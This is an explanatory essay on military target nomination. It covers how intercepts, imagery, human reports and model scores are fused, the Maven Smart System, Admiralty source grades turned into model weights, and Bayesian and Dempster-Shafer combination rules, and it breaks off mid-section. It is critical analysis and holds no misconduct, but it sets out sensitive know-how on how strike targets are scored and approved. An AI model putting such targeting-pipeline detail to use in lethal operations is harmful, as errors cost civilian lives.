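# How fused targeting intelligence loses track of its sources

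## How separate intelligence reports become one target nomination

Before an air force attacks a building, its intelligence staff assemble intercepted calls, satellite and drone pictures, accounts from people on the ground and, increasingly, the outputs of statistical models. From this material they write a target nomination, a formal proposal to approve a place, object or person for attack. Intelligence staffs use the term "fusion" for combining several sources into one estimate or conclusion. They do it because sources that prove little alone can prove a lot together. Software now does much of the combining, and the officer who approves the strike may see the conclusion well before the reports behind it.

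The definition of a target determines what the sources have to establish. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. NATO defines a target more widely, as any area, structure, object, person or group of people against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means, and the United States has entered a reservation against that definition. Under the US definition, a nomination is a claim about what a place or person does for the enemy. Function is harder to observe than position or shape, and this difficulty causes much of the trouble with fused intelligence.

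### Four kinds of report

In an invented case, four reports support the claim that a walled compound on the edge of a town is an enemy command post: an intercept, an image detection, a human report and a model score.

The intercept is signals intelligence, which is collected from communications and other electronic emissions such as radar. It can supply a speaker's words, the time, the devices at either end and often a rough position. Of the four kinds, it is the most likely to catch an officer giving orders. But it locates a transmitter, and analysts must infer the link to a person. People lend and sell phones, and a commander who expects interception can put his antenna some distance from his desk. The position's margin of error may also cover several neighbouring buildings.

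Imagery is strong where signals are weak. It fixes a location precisely and shows buildings, vehicles, antennas, guards and the changes between two dates. It gives much less evidence of what a site is used for, since a mast and a row of parked trucks could belong to a command post or a haulage firm. A picture of a roof doesn't show who is under it, and a building can keep the same outline for years after its occupants change. In February 2026, a US missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, that had once been part of a military base (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

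A human report is an account from a person, who may be a paid agent, a detainee, a defector or a neighbour. That person can describe what happens inside a building and who gives the orders there, which overhead cameras cannot show. The report's reliability depends on the person's access, memory and motive. A neighbour may be repeating a rumour or acting on a grudge, and an officer cannot tell which from the report alone.

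Model inference differs from the other three because it collects nothing and only interprets data that another kind of collection supplied. A model trained on past examples might draw a box round a vehicle and label it, or rate a site by its resemblance to known command posts. This can be very useful when nobody has time to look at every picture, but whether it counts as an additional source depends on what went into it. In the compound's case, model inference contributed to two of the four reports, because the image detection also comes from a computer-vision program that searched the picture for military objects.

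Nominating a person requires more from all four kinds than nominating a compound, which stays where it is. Staff must establish both who the person is and where he is at the moment of the strike.

### From first report to approval

*Target Development Standards* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2016) sets out the US procedure in eight steps, from first nomination to maintaining the finished lists. Suppose the compound goes through it. An analyst first files a "target development nomination", which only asks for further study; the proposal to attack comes later. Any combatant command (one of the main US joint headquarters), military service or supporting agency can file one. Staff enter the compound in a shared database and build an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that holds the intelligence, images and legal notes. The folder has an open section where staff can add sourcing. The database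 holds the serial numbers of the source documents from the start, but these only identify the documents and don't show how heavily the conclusion relies on each one.

Once reviewers at the command have checked the file against the standards, the compound becomes a candidate target and is eligible for vetting. In vetting, intelligence agencies check the accuracy of the intelligence behind the candidate, though the commander may skip this step. By default the request goes to four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery, and the National Security Agency, which handles signals. They have ten working days to answer, or 48 hours if the request is urgent. The Joint Chiefs recommend about 20 candidates per session. Each agency can concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. An agency with no intelligence of its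 own on the site must abstain and state the reason, which keeps it from endorsing a claim based on other agencies' work.

Each agency votes on whether the folder accurately describes the intelligence from its own discipline. The signals agency can confirm that the intercept supports what the folder claims for it, and the imagery agency can do the same for the picture. Four votes to concur therefore do not show that the pieces of intelligence are independent of one another.

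Operations staff and lawyers then take over for validation. A legal adviser recommends whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a designated authority, typically a general or admiral, decides. The adviser considers whether the force may attack the compound if it is a command post, and relies on the agencies to establish that it is one. If approved, the compound goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, and is then valid for planning. The air, land and sea components next pick targets from the lists and nominate them for attack in a given period. Staff merge these nominations into one list in order of priority, validate the targets again, this time for engagement, and put the list to the commander of the joint force. The compound is now one entry among many on that list, and the four reports behind it are in the folder.

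Targets that turn up during the current day's operations go through a compressed version of this process, which US doctrine calls dynamic targeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour but accept less detail before the strike. They consider a target fully developed when the intelligence is sufficient for the operational and legal requirements. This test does not specify a number of sources or a probability.

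### Three places to combine

A person or a program combines the separate reports into one entry on the target list. Engineers usually distinguish three stages at which this can happen, and the choice of stage determines what record of the sources can be kept.

Software can combine raw data. For example, a program can cross two receivers' bearings on a transmitter to get a position that neither receiver had, or lay an infrared image over a radar image and search both at once for vehicles. This method loses the least information. The record can list the feeds and the time of each, but not what each sensor concluded, because there were no separate conclusions. An analyst who wants to know what the infrared image contributed has to run the program again without it, which requires the stored data. The method also works only on material that a program can align in time and space, which excludes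 reports such as a conversation with a neighbour.

Different kinds of intelligence are more often combined as features, which are inputs to a model, such as the number of vehicles in the yard or of transmissions per day. Each feature has a weight that sets how much it counts, and the model uses all the features to calculate a score. The model's record can include every value, every weight and, if the designers kept it, a link from each value to the raw reporting, meaning the original intercept, image or human report before anyone analysed or scored it. The score can't reflect anything the features leave out. For example, if a feature only counts calls, three calls on Tuesday are the same input whether or not the caller was ordering an attack.

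The remaining option is to let each analyst or system reach a conclusion separately and then combine the conclusions by discussion, by vote or by a rule of probability. Vetting works roughly like this. This method leaves the most readable record, showing who reached each conclusion and any dissent. But the conclusions are passed on without the evidence behind them, so two analysts who read the same intercept appear to have produced two separate findings. Intelligence officers use the term circular reporting for the general fault, in which one original report returns by several routes and is counted as several reports.

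### Maven Smart System

Large systems chain these methods together. The prominent current example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 and applied computer vision to drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is a detailed 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It cites the journalist Katrina Manson's count of 179 data sources feeding the system at US Central Command in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data sources include drone video, satellite pictures, radar, signals intelligence and documents. Computer-vision models search the video and satellite feeds and put a yellow box round each possible target, and a user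 then confirms or rejects the label.

Language models came later. In late 2024 Palantir added Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which the Pentagon has since moved to replace after a dispute over permitted uses. According to CSIS, Palantir's documentation describes three tools: Maven Threads analyzes documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants, and Maven Logic lets users build functions on top of a language model without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the imagery agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time. Those detections are already conclusions drawn from images, so a pattern found among them is a conclusion one step further from the images. US officials put the volume of text at about 6 million pages a day, according to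 UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, an October 2026 item that relays Defense News.

The number of Maven Smart System users has grown quickly. In May 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A year later it reportedly had more than 20,000. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NATO bought the system for its European headquarters in 2025 and announced in June 2026 that it was fully operational (TVN24, *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, relaying Reuters).

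The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war against Iran, or about 340 a day. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* puts the system's capacity at up to 1,000 nominations an hour but gives no source, so the figure deserves some caution.

A single display does not necessarily hide sources. Klare quotes Stanley telling a Palantir conference in March 2026 that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems. Staff moved detections between them by hand, which made it easy to lose track of where something came from. On Maven, a user can at least switch between sensors' views without leaving the screen. The loss may be due more to the smaller number of people. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about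 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff, but 20 people cannot have read as much as 2,000. Human approval can also come very shortly before the shot. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with the company in May 2026 that a military can automate the sequence up to the point where a human approves the target and the software connects sensor to weapon.

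### The compound in numbers

Example figures for the invented compound can show what an approving officer might want to know. Before any of the four reports arrives, analysts put the probability that the compound is a command post at 0.10, meaning that one in ten compounds like it is one. This probability is called the prior, and the probability after the evidence is called the posterior.

Each report then has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a call like the intercepted one would turn up within a week at 60 of every 100 real command posts and at 10 of every 100 other compounds, the ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6. Rates of 6 and 1 in 100 would give the same ratio, so the ratio does not show how rare the report is. A ratio of 1 means that the report is useless as evidence, and anything below 1 counts against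 the claim. Intelligence staff will seldom have such clear counts, and real ratios would rest on judgement or, for a model, on its test results.

| Report | Content | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | A speaker at the compound passes on orders | 6 |
| Image detection | Software labels military vehicles and antennas in the yard | 3 |
| Human report | A local source names the compound as a headquarters | 4 |
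| Model score | Software rates the site as similar to known command posts | 2 |

A ratio of 6 multiplies the odds of the claim by six, not its probability. A prior probability of 0.10 is odds of 1 to 9. The intercept, the strongest of the four reports, raises the odds to 6 to 9, which is a probability of 0.40. On that report alone, the compound is still more likely to be something else. All four reports together would raise the probability far higher, provided each contributes information the others do not.

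The officer now asks where the nomination came from, and may want a list of the sources the staff used. Provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what anyone did to it, provides that list. For the compound, the list is four documents, each with its own serial number.

The officer might instead be asking whether the sources were independent. Corroboration is support from a second source that does not depend on the first, and a list cannot show it. Even if the neighbour had heard about the headquarters from the man whose call was intercepted, or the scoring model had used the intercept as an input, the list would still have four accurate entries and the ratios in the table would be the same.

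The question could also be which report the conclusion depends on. Full source attribution means knowing which source supports a conclusion and how much the conclusion depends on it. To find out, someone has to remove a report and check whether the case for the strike still holds. The intercept is the natural one to try because it has the largest ratio. But if the model score already includes the intercept as an input, deleting it from the list removes only part of its influence, and the officer would believe that the nomination could stand without it.

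## Turning source grades into model weights

The human report on the compound has a likelihood ratio of 4, which somebody has to arrive at. A conventional scoring model can't work from the neighbour's own words, but it can use a source grade, in which an intelligence officer rates the source with a letter and the information with a number. The grade goes through several conversions before it affects the score, and each one drops something an approving officer might want to know.

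### The Admiralty code

NATO forces take their grades from the Admiralty code, a system that the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War. The letter in each grade rates the source's reliability, based mostly on its past record, and the number rates the credibility of the item, based mostly on how it compares with other information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
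|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

E and 5 are the worst grades, although F and 6 come after them in the table. A source with a bad record gets an E. An informant who has never reported before gets an F, even if he is an excellent witness. The older NATO standard, in the text that Valentina Dragos posted, reserves 6 for a new item that can't be compared with the target's known behaviour. It gives a 5 to an item that contradicts earlier reporting or conflicts markedly with the established pattern.

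A rating of 5 therefore depends on the existing picture being right. If the enemy staff moved out of the compound last month, the first informant to report it will contradict everything on file, and his correct report will be "improbable" under the standard.

A grade of 1 has the opposite problem, because it depends on other reports. If an officer raised the neighbour's report to 1 because the intercept agreed with it, a model that uses both the neighbour's grade and the intercept counts the intercept twice.

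### How officers use the grades

The standard tells officers to judge the letter and the number independently, but in practice the two tend to match. A 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace, summarised in Samet's *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975), examined reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half the reports had both ratings. Of those that did, 87% had a matching pair (A1, B2, C3 and so on down to F6), and 74% were rated B2. In a 2019 review of the system, Irwin and Mandel suggested that B2 is the safe choice for a grader because it marks a report as valuable without sounding overconfident. They also criticised the criteria as vague. A model input that has the same value about three-quarters of the time can't do much to separate good reports from bad.

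Baker and Mace then gave the task to officers on an intelligence course and compared their grades with the instructors' answers. The officers differed from the instructors on the letter about 15% of the time and on the number 49% of the time. A flow chart that led them through the decision did not help.

Samet, a researcher at the US Army Research Institute, tested how officers read the grades. He studied 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, after excluding another 12 for incoherent answers. They did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, the captains saw a report's letter and estimated the probability of each number, or saw the number and estimated the probability of each letter. Ten treated the two as independent, as the field manual required. The other 27 expected an A to come with a 1, a C with a 3, and so on. When he asked them directly, 24 of the 37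 said they could not make the two judgements independently.

The captains also estimated the probability that a report with a given grade was true. They largely agreed on the order, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between any two of them, but much less on the values. One officer took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance that the report was true, and another took it to mean 80%. Estimates for "possibly true" had the same spread. On average, a drop of one step in the number lowered the probability by about 0.15 and a drop of one step in the letter lowered it by about 0.07, so the captains gave the number about twice the influence.

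In a newer test by Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public rated reports on sliders from 0 to 100, seeing only each report's grade. The analysts judged an E1 report more likely to be accurate than an A5 report, but they rated the A5 information more trustworthy. The ranking of the two grades therefore depends on whether the reader wants to know about accuracy or trustworthiness, and a single number can preserve only one ranking. The public also found A5 more trustworthy but showed no clear preference on accuracy. Otherwise the two groups answered much alike.

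It is less clear whether a conflict between letter and number makes people's judgements inconsistent. In a 2023 experiment, Mandel and colleagues found that analysts repeated their own judgements less faithfully when the two ratings disagreed. Kelly and colleagues attribute this largely to how the experiment measured error. With a different measure, answers were most stable for grades in partial conflict, such as A3, in both the new data and the old. The samples are small, and I wouldn't build a system on either result.

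### From grade to score

To use these grades in a model, a designer would ordinarily convert each one into a number and use it as a feature. The model would then learn a weight for each feature from past cases and add up the weighted features. Particular targeting systems may do this differently.

The designer first converts each scale to scores from 5 down to 1, so that A becomes 5 and E becomes 1, while 1 ("confirmed") becomes 5 and 5 ("improbable") becomes 1. This assumes that the steps are equally large, which is roughly how Samet's captains read them. The harm comes from what the scores leave out. An officer who graded a source C may have noted that he is good on convoys but guesses about people, or that he heard the story from a cousin. The C becomes a 3, which includes neither those notes nor the officer's name, though a stricter officer would have given the same source a D.

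F and 6 do not belong on the scale. Samet left both out of his probability tasks because he saw no way to assign them a number. Coding F as 0 ranks a new informant below a known liar, and coding it as 3 rates him fairly reliable on no evidence. Dropping the report may lose the only eyewitness account. A better method is to add a separate yes-or-no feature for "reliability not judged", with its own weight. Reports that arrive without any grade, as most did in the 1968 exercise, need another such feature, because an officer who tried to judge the source and could not has done something different from one who left the box empty.

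The designer next loses information by merging the two scales into one feature. Three versions of the neighbour's report that the compound is a headquarters show what happens if the feature is a plain sum.

| Grade | Total | Mean probability, Samet's captains | What the officer should understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0.38 | A source with an excellent record contradicts earlier reporting |
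| C3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0.60 | An ordinary source makes a claim that may be true |
| E1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0.75 | A source with a bad record repeats what others have confirmed |

The model can't distinguish these reports, although the captains rated E1 almost twice as likely to be true as A5. Those ratings are the captains' beliefs, and Samet did not check how often such reports were right. The reports also call for different actions. With the A5, somebody should go back to the source and the earlier reporting, because one of them is wrong. With the E1, the officer should look at whoever confirmed the report, because the neighbour hardly matters.

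The model can do better if it keeps the scales apart and learns a weight for each. Weights of 1 for the letter and 2 for the number, close to the captains' own, give totals of 7 for A5, 9 for C3 and 11 for E1, which is the order the captains chose. But A3 and C2 now total 11 as well. The captains gave these a mean probability of 0.74 each, against 0.75 for E1, so the tie is harmless if the model only has to estimate how likely a report is to be true. It does matter for deciding what to check next, because an A3 rests on one good source whom nobody has confirmed, while an E1 rests on other people's reports.

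Most sites have several reports, but the model needs a fixed number of features, so the designer has to summarise again, perhaps with an average. Using the plain sum, an A1 and an E5 average to 6, as do two C3s. The officer would want to know that a trusted source and an unreliable one disagree about the compound, but the average removes that information.

When the model then learns its weights, it can learn only how useful "a local human source graded C3" has been in past cases, averaged over everyone who fits that description, unless the designer gives it each source's identity. A good informant and a bad one with the same description therefore get the same weight. Once the weighted features are combined into a score, a method that divides the score among its inputs can show the officer how much human reporting contributed, but not who the source was or why anyone believed him.

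### The case for converting anyway

The experiments show that people interpret the grades inconsistently, so none of this justifies leaving the grades to human interpretation. A formula at least gives an A3 the same value every time, whoever is on shift. In a February 1970 letter that Samet cites, NATO's intelligence staff argued that numbers would suit future automated systems as well as manual procedures, and that officers would understand them equally well in any language. Samet went further and proposed replacing both scales with one estimate of the probability that the report is true. That estimate would take into account the source's track record, which the staff would maintain separately.

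There is also evidence that statistical treatment improves on analysts' unaided judgments. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave analysts a probability task. Those recently trained in a structured technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, did slightly worse than those without the training. But a statistical procedure that began by making each analyst's probabilities consistent with one another reduced the average error by 61%. The task used numerical probabilities rather than letter grades, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

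The strongest reason to convert grades into weights is that a staff with enough cases can check a weight against what happened. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a large set of such claims can show which. Similarly, if 0.60 is the right weight for C3 reports, about 60 in every 100 of them should prove true.

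That requires data that armed forces may not have. To check the ratio of 4 for the neighbour's report, a staff would need records of compounds that turned out to be command posts and compounds that did not, along with what comparable informants had said about each beforehand. The staff would also have to learn what each compound was from a source other than those informants, such as a ground search or captured documents.

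The hardest sites to verify are those the staff considered and rejected, because nobody has much reason to inspect them. Without that information, analysts can't calculate a false-alarm rate or a likelihood ratio. If they instead counted every approved target as a true one, the model would learn what persuades approving officers rather than which targets are real.

Riehle (2025) finds the same difficulty in intelligence analysis generally in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* He describes three tests that agencies have applied to their products: whether the work met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. He considers none perfect. The first is the easiest because a reviewer can apply it without learning what was in the compound.

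### A separate reliability for each source

If the problem is that one weight covers a whole type of source, the obvious fix is to give each source its own. To see the gain in the compound example, suppose half the local informants are good and half are bad, and both kinds see equal numbers of sites. A good informant names 80 of 100 real command posts and wrongly names 10 of 100 other compounds, so his ratio is 8. A bad informant names 40 and wrongly names 20, so his ratio is 2. Pooled, the informants name 60 of every 100 command posts and wrongly name 15 of every 100 other compounds, which gives the ratio of 4 in the table.

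With the prior of 0.10, the pooled ratio gives a probability of 0.31 that the compound is a command post. That probability should be 0.47 if the neighbour is a good informant and 0.18 if he is a bad one. The pooled model is accurate for this type of source as a whole but wrong for each individual source.

Separate parameters for each informant would fix this if there were enough verified cases for each one, but there usually won't be. Over ten ordinary compounds, a good informant is expected to make one false report, and a bad informant has a better than one-in-three chance of making no more than one.

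Statisticians often handle short records by starting each new source at the average for his type and adjusting the estimate as evidence comes in. This also suits the F grade, because an unknown source gets the average with a wide margin of error. But the estimate moves slowly. If the average counts for as much as 20 past command posts and 20 other sites, a good informant who performs exactly as expected on ten of each moves from a ratio of 4 to 5. After 100 of each he reaches about 7. Combination rules that discount an unreliable source need the same figure, so they don't avoid the problem.

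Samet suggested rating sources that report often separately on different subjects. This makes sense because an agent may report well on convoys and badly on headquarters, but it splits a record that is already short. It probably works only for the few sources that report constantly, such as a sensor or a long-serving agent.

One parameter per source may also be too few. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) found that when people combined estimates from several sources, a source's expertise mainly determined how much weight its estimate got, while its bias shifted the estimate itself, so the two needed separate treatment. A neighbour with a grudge against the compound's owner is biased about one family but may be accurate about the bridge. Lowering his weight would reduce the influence of both reports, when only the one about the compound needs correcting.

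Even a well-estimated parameter doesn't describe the circumstances of an individual intelligence report. A source with a good record can still pass on hearsay. The grader's note would reveal this, so the practical fix is to keep the note, the original grade and the grader's name in a record linked to the feature. That takes little storage, but access is harder to arrange. Agencies that run human sources protect those sources' identities, and the approving officer may not have clearance to open the linked file.

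## How combining evidence can hide disagreement between sources

Once every report on the compound has a likelihood ratio, even a rough one, software can combine the reports with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The rule is simplest in odds form, where the software multiplies the prior odds by each report's likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds.

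The four ratios multiply to 6 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 144. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the posterior odds are 144 to 9, or 16 to 1. That is a probability of about 0.94, compared with 0.40 from the intercept alone.

The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent among real command posts and also among compounds that are something else. Within each group, compounds with an intercept must be no more likely than the others to have a human report. The reports can still tend to occur together overall, because command posts produce all of them. But if the neighbour got his story from the man on the telephone, his report adds almost nothing to the intercept. Its true ratio is then close to 1, and the probability is 0.80. Old designations and recycled model outputs violate the independence assumption in the same way.

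### Two ways to reach 0.50

Suppose an analyst now finds the compound on a health ministry's list of clinics. If 4 in 100 ordinary compounds are on such a list but only 1 in 400 command posts are, the listing has a likelihood ratio of 1/16. The odds that the compound is a command post fall from 16:1 to 1:1, a probability of 0.50.

Another compound has the same prior but only one report, with a likelihood ratio of 9. Its posterior probability is also 0.50.

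An officer who sees only the probability cannot tell the two compounds apart, though they need different follow-up. The compound with one report needs more intelligence collection. For the listed compound, someone should find out whether the list is out of date, whether staff matched the entry to the right building, or whether a headquarters occupies part of a working clinic.

The two figures also differ in how far they could move if the evidence behind them is bad. The second compound's figure returns to 0.10 without its only report. The listed compound's figure rises to 0.94 if the listing is worthless, and falls below 0.01 if the four reports are worthless and the listing is sound.

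If all the ratios are right, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability, 0.50, for both compounds, and a further report with a ratio of 4 would raise both to 0.80. But strong evidence on both sides is a reason to doubt that all the ratios are right, and the final probability doesn't show that the evidence conflicted.

### Leaving some belief on "don't know"

Dempster-Shafer theory is the best-known attempt to keep ignorance separate from evenly balanced evidence. The statistician Arthur Dempster published its basis in 1967, and Glenn Shafer expanded it into a book in 1976. Sentz and Ferson (2002) illustrate the motive for it in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a survey for Sandia National Laboratories. In their example, an expert thinks there is a 0.3 chance that component A caused a failure and knows nothing about components B and C. Ordinary probability requires assigning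 the remaining 0.7, and the usual convention gives B and C precise probabilities of 0.35 each, although the expert has never examined either.

In Dempster-Shafer theory, the analyst begins with a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. Each source divides a total of 1 into portions called belief masses, which it can put on a single answer or on a group of answers without choosing among them. Mass on the whole list means "don't know", so the expert could put 0.3 on component A and 0.7 on "don't know".

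Each answer then has a belief, which is the mass that specifically supports it, and a plausibility, which is all the mass that does not contradict it. Component A has a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 1.

The compound's likelihood ratios convert easily into masses. Under one convention, a report with a ratio of 6 puts 5/6 on "command post" and 1/6 on "don't know", and a report with a ratio of 3 puts 2/3 and 1/3. A ratio below 1 supports "something else" instead, so the clinic listing puts 15/16 on "something else" and 1/16 on "don't know". This convention gives the Bayesian answer once the analyst adds the prior.

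To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies every mass of one by every mass of the other and assigns each product to whatever the two claims have in common. "Command post" and "don't know" have "command post" in common, but "command post" and "something else" have nothing in common, so their product counts as conflict. K is the total of these conflicting products. The rule discards K and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K so that they add up to 1.

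The four supporting reports never contradict one another, so K is 0. Their "don't know" masses multiply to 1/144, and the remaining 0.993 goes to "command post". Adding the listing changes this a great deal:

| The four reports | The clinic listing | Product | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command post, 0.993 | Something else, 0.938 | 0.931 | Conflict (K) |
| Command post, 0.993 | Don't know, 0.063 | 0.062 | Command post |
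| Don't know, 0.007 | Something else, 0.938 | 0.007 | Something else |
| Don't know, 0.007 | Don't know, 0.063 | 0.0004 | Don't know |

The rule deletes the 0.931 and scales up the rest, which leaves a belief of 0.90 in "command post". The compound with a single report of ratio 9 has a belief of 0.89. Both figures leave out the prior, which would bring the two compounds back to 0.50. The theory can represent ignorance, yet its main output is again almost the same for a sharp conflict and for thin evidence. If the software keeps K, it can distinguish them, because K is 0.93 for the conflict and 0 for the thin evidence.

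### Zadeh's two doctors

In a 1984 review of Shafer's book, Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, gave an example in which deleting the conflict produces an absurd answer. Two doctors examine a patient. One gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour.

Four products are above zero. Meningitis against concussion is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and meningitis against tumour and tumour against concussion are 0.0099 each. These three pairs are contradictions, so K is the sum of their products, 0.9999. The only agreement is tumour with tumour, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dividing that by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, gives 1, so the rule makes a tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

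*An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows that the answer is 1 for any small masses the doctors give the tumour, not just 0.01, even if the two masses differ. Multiplying the doctors' figures as ordinary probabilities, with equal priors, also gives the tumour a probability of 1.

Combining the two opinions rules out both diagnoses because each doctor gave the other's diagnosis zero mass, and anything multiplied by zero is zero. Software can easily create the same problem. If a program's only labels are "command post", "depot" and "barracks", it gives "clinic" zero mass because nobody supplied that label, and no later report can raise it.

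El-Mahassni and White (2015), in *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion*, work through a military example for the Australian defence department, sponsored by the manager of its Joint Strike Fighter programme. Two sensors observe one target. They assign 0.7 and 0.6 to the same friendly type and less to various hostile and neutral types, and Dempster's rule combines these into a mass of 0.91 for the friendly type. Adding a third sensor that assigns 0.6 to a neutral type and 0.4 to "don't know" leaves that mass unchanged, because the second sensor had assigned zero to that neutral type. Only K, the measure of conflict between the sensors, changes, rising from 0.54 to 0.82.

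### Replies to Zadeh

One reply to Zadeh's example is that the rule works properly and the problem is how he modelled the situation. Rolf Haenni argued this in 2005, according to *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package. A zero means that the doctor has ruled the diagnosis out. If one doctor really has ruled out concussion and the other has ruled out meningitis, a tumour is the only diagnosis left, and it is right to be certain of it. But few people who hear the example believe that the doctors meant to rule out those diagnoses completely.

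The tutorial remodels the example by giving each doctor a separate list, meningitis or tumour for one and concussion or tumour for the other, and assuming only that at least one doctor is right. This puts 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion" without choosing between them, and the tumour's plausibility falls to 0.02. *DSmT*, which shares Zadeh's criticism of the rule, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved, including the odd result that the size of the small masses makes no difference. That is true, but it matters less in practice than whether either doctor should have given the other's diagnosis zero mass.

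Shafer's remedy is discounting. The analyst decides how far to trust each source, scales down its masses accordingly and moves the difference to "don't know". With only 1% taken from each doctor, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.49 each and the tumour 0.015, so even a small allowance for error removes the absurd result. But the analyst must again estimate each source's reliability, and armed forces seldom have enough verified cases to do that. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects strongly to discounting as a repair that analysts apply after they have seen a result they dislike. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply if staff set the discounts before they see the reports.

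The other replies change the rule. Philippe Smets proposed leaving out the division and keeping the contradictory mass separate, on "none of the listed answers", because the list may be incomplete. The compound, for example, might be a police station, which nobody had thought to list. Ronald Yager also left out the division but moved that mass to "don't know". Sentz and Ferson describe his rule as the more honest treatment of the evidence, though they note that it gives the tumour less belief than either doctor did.

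Smarandache and Dezert, in *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion*, propose returning each contradictory product to the answers that produced it. Their most refined rule, PCR5, divides each product in proportion to the masses the sources put on those answers. The 0.9801 from meningitis against concussion is split equally, because both doctors were equally confident. The 0.0099 from meningitis against tumour is split 99 to 1. The totals are 0.49985 each for meningitis and concussion and 0.0003 for the tumour.

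| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Mass elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Dempster, after discounting each doctor by 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.015 | 0.005 on "don't know" |
| At least one doctor is right | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0198 on other pairs |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on "none of these" |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on "don't know" |
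| PCR5 | 0.49985 | 0.49985 | 0.0003 | None |

Most of the debate has been about which row gives the most sensible diagnosis, but the rows rank differently for an officer who needs to know that the sources disagree. PCR5 gives a reasonable bet, but two doctors who each said "half meningitis, half concussion" would produce nearly the same row. Yager's 0.9999 on "don't know" could come from two doctors who had not seen the patient. Smets's rule shows the conflict, though it mixes disagreement between the doctors with the chance that the list of diagnoses is incomplete. The rule that assumes one doctor is right comes closest to describing the disagreement, since its largest mass names the two rival diagnoses. But El-Mahassni and White point out that if one source puts all its mass on "don't know", the combined result is entirely "don't know" too, whatever the others contribute.

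Smarandache and Dezert concede that "any fusion combination rule is at some degree ad-hoc", but the choice of rule still affects the result. With Yager's rule, the order in which reports arrive can change the answer. For the three sensors above, El-Mahassni and White list 0.17 for the friendly type, 0.32 for the neutral one and 0.49 for "don't know". Combining the second and third sensors before the first would instead give the friendly type 0.59 and the neutral one 0.06. Yager's solution is to keep the conflict separate until every source is in, and only then move it to "don't know". This requires the software to store the conflict, which an officer would also need it to do in order to see the conflict.

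Software usually has to convert the masses into ordinary probabilities before anyone can act on them, and this step can hide a disagreement. El-Mahassni and White applied four published conversions to the same set of combined masses. Two made a friendly type the most likely, at 0.42 and 0.43, one made a hostile type the most likely, at 0.51, and one gave three types a third each. With a threshold of 0.5 for declaring an identity, only the hostile result would have led to a decision.

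### Conflict in neural networks

Evidential deep learning uses the same arithmetic. In these methods, a neural network outputs belief masses, including one for "don't know", instead of plain probabilities. Designers often train one such network for each sensor or kind of data and fuse the outputs with a form of Dempster's rule. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which conflict between the sources appears only in the divisor.

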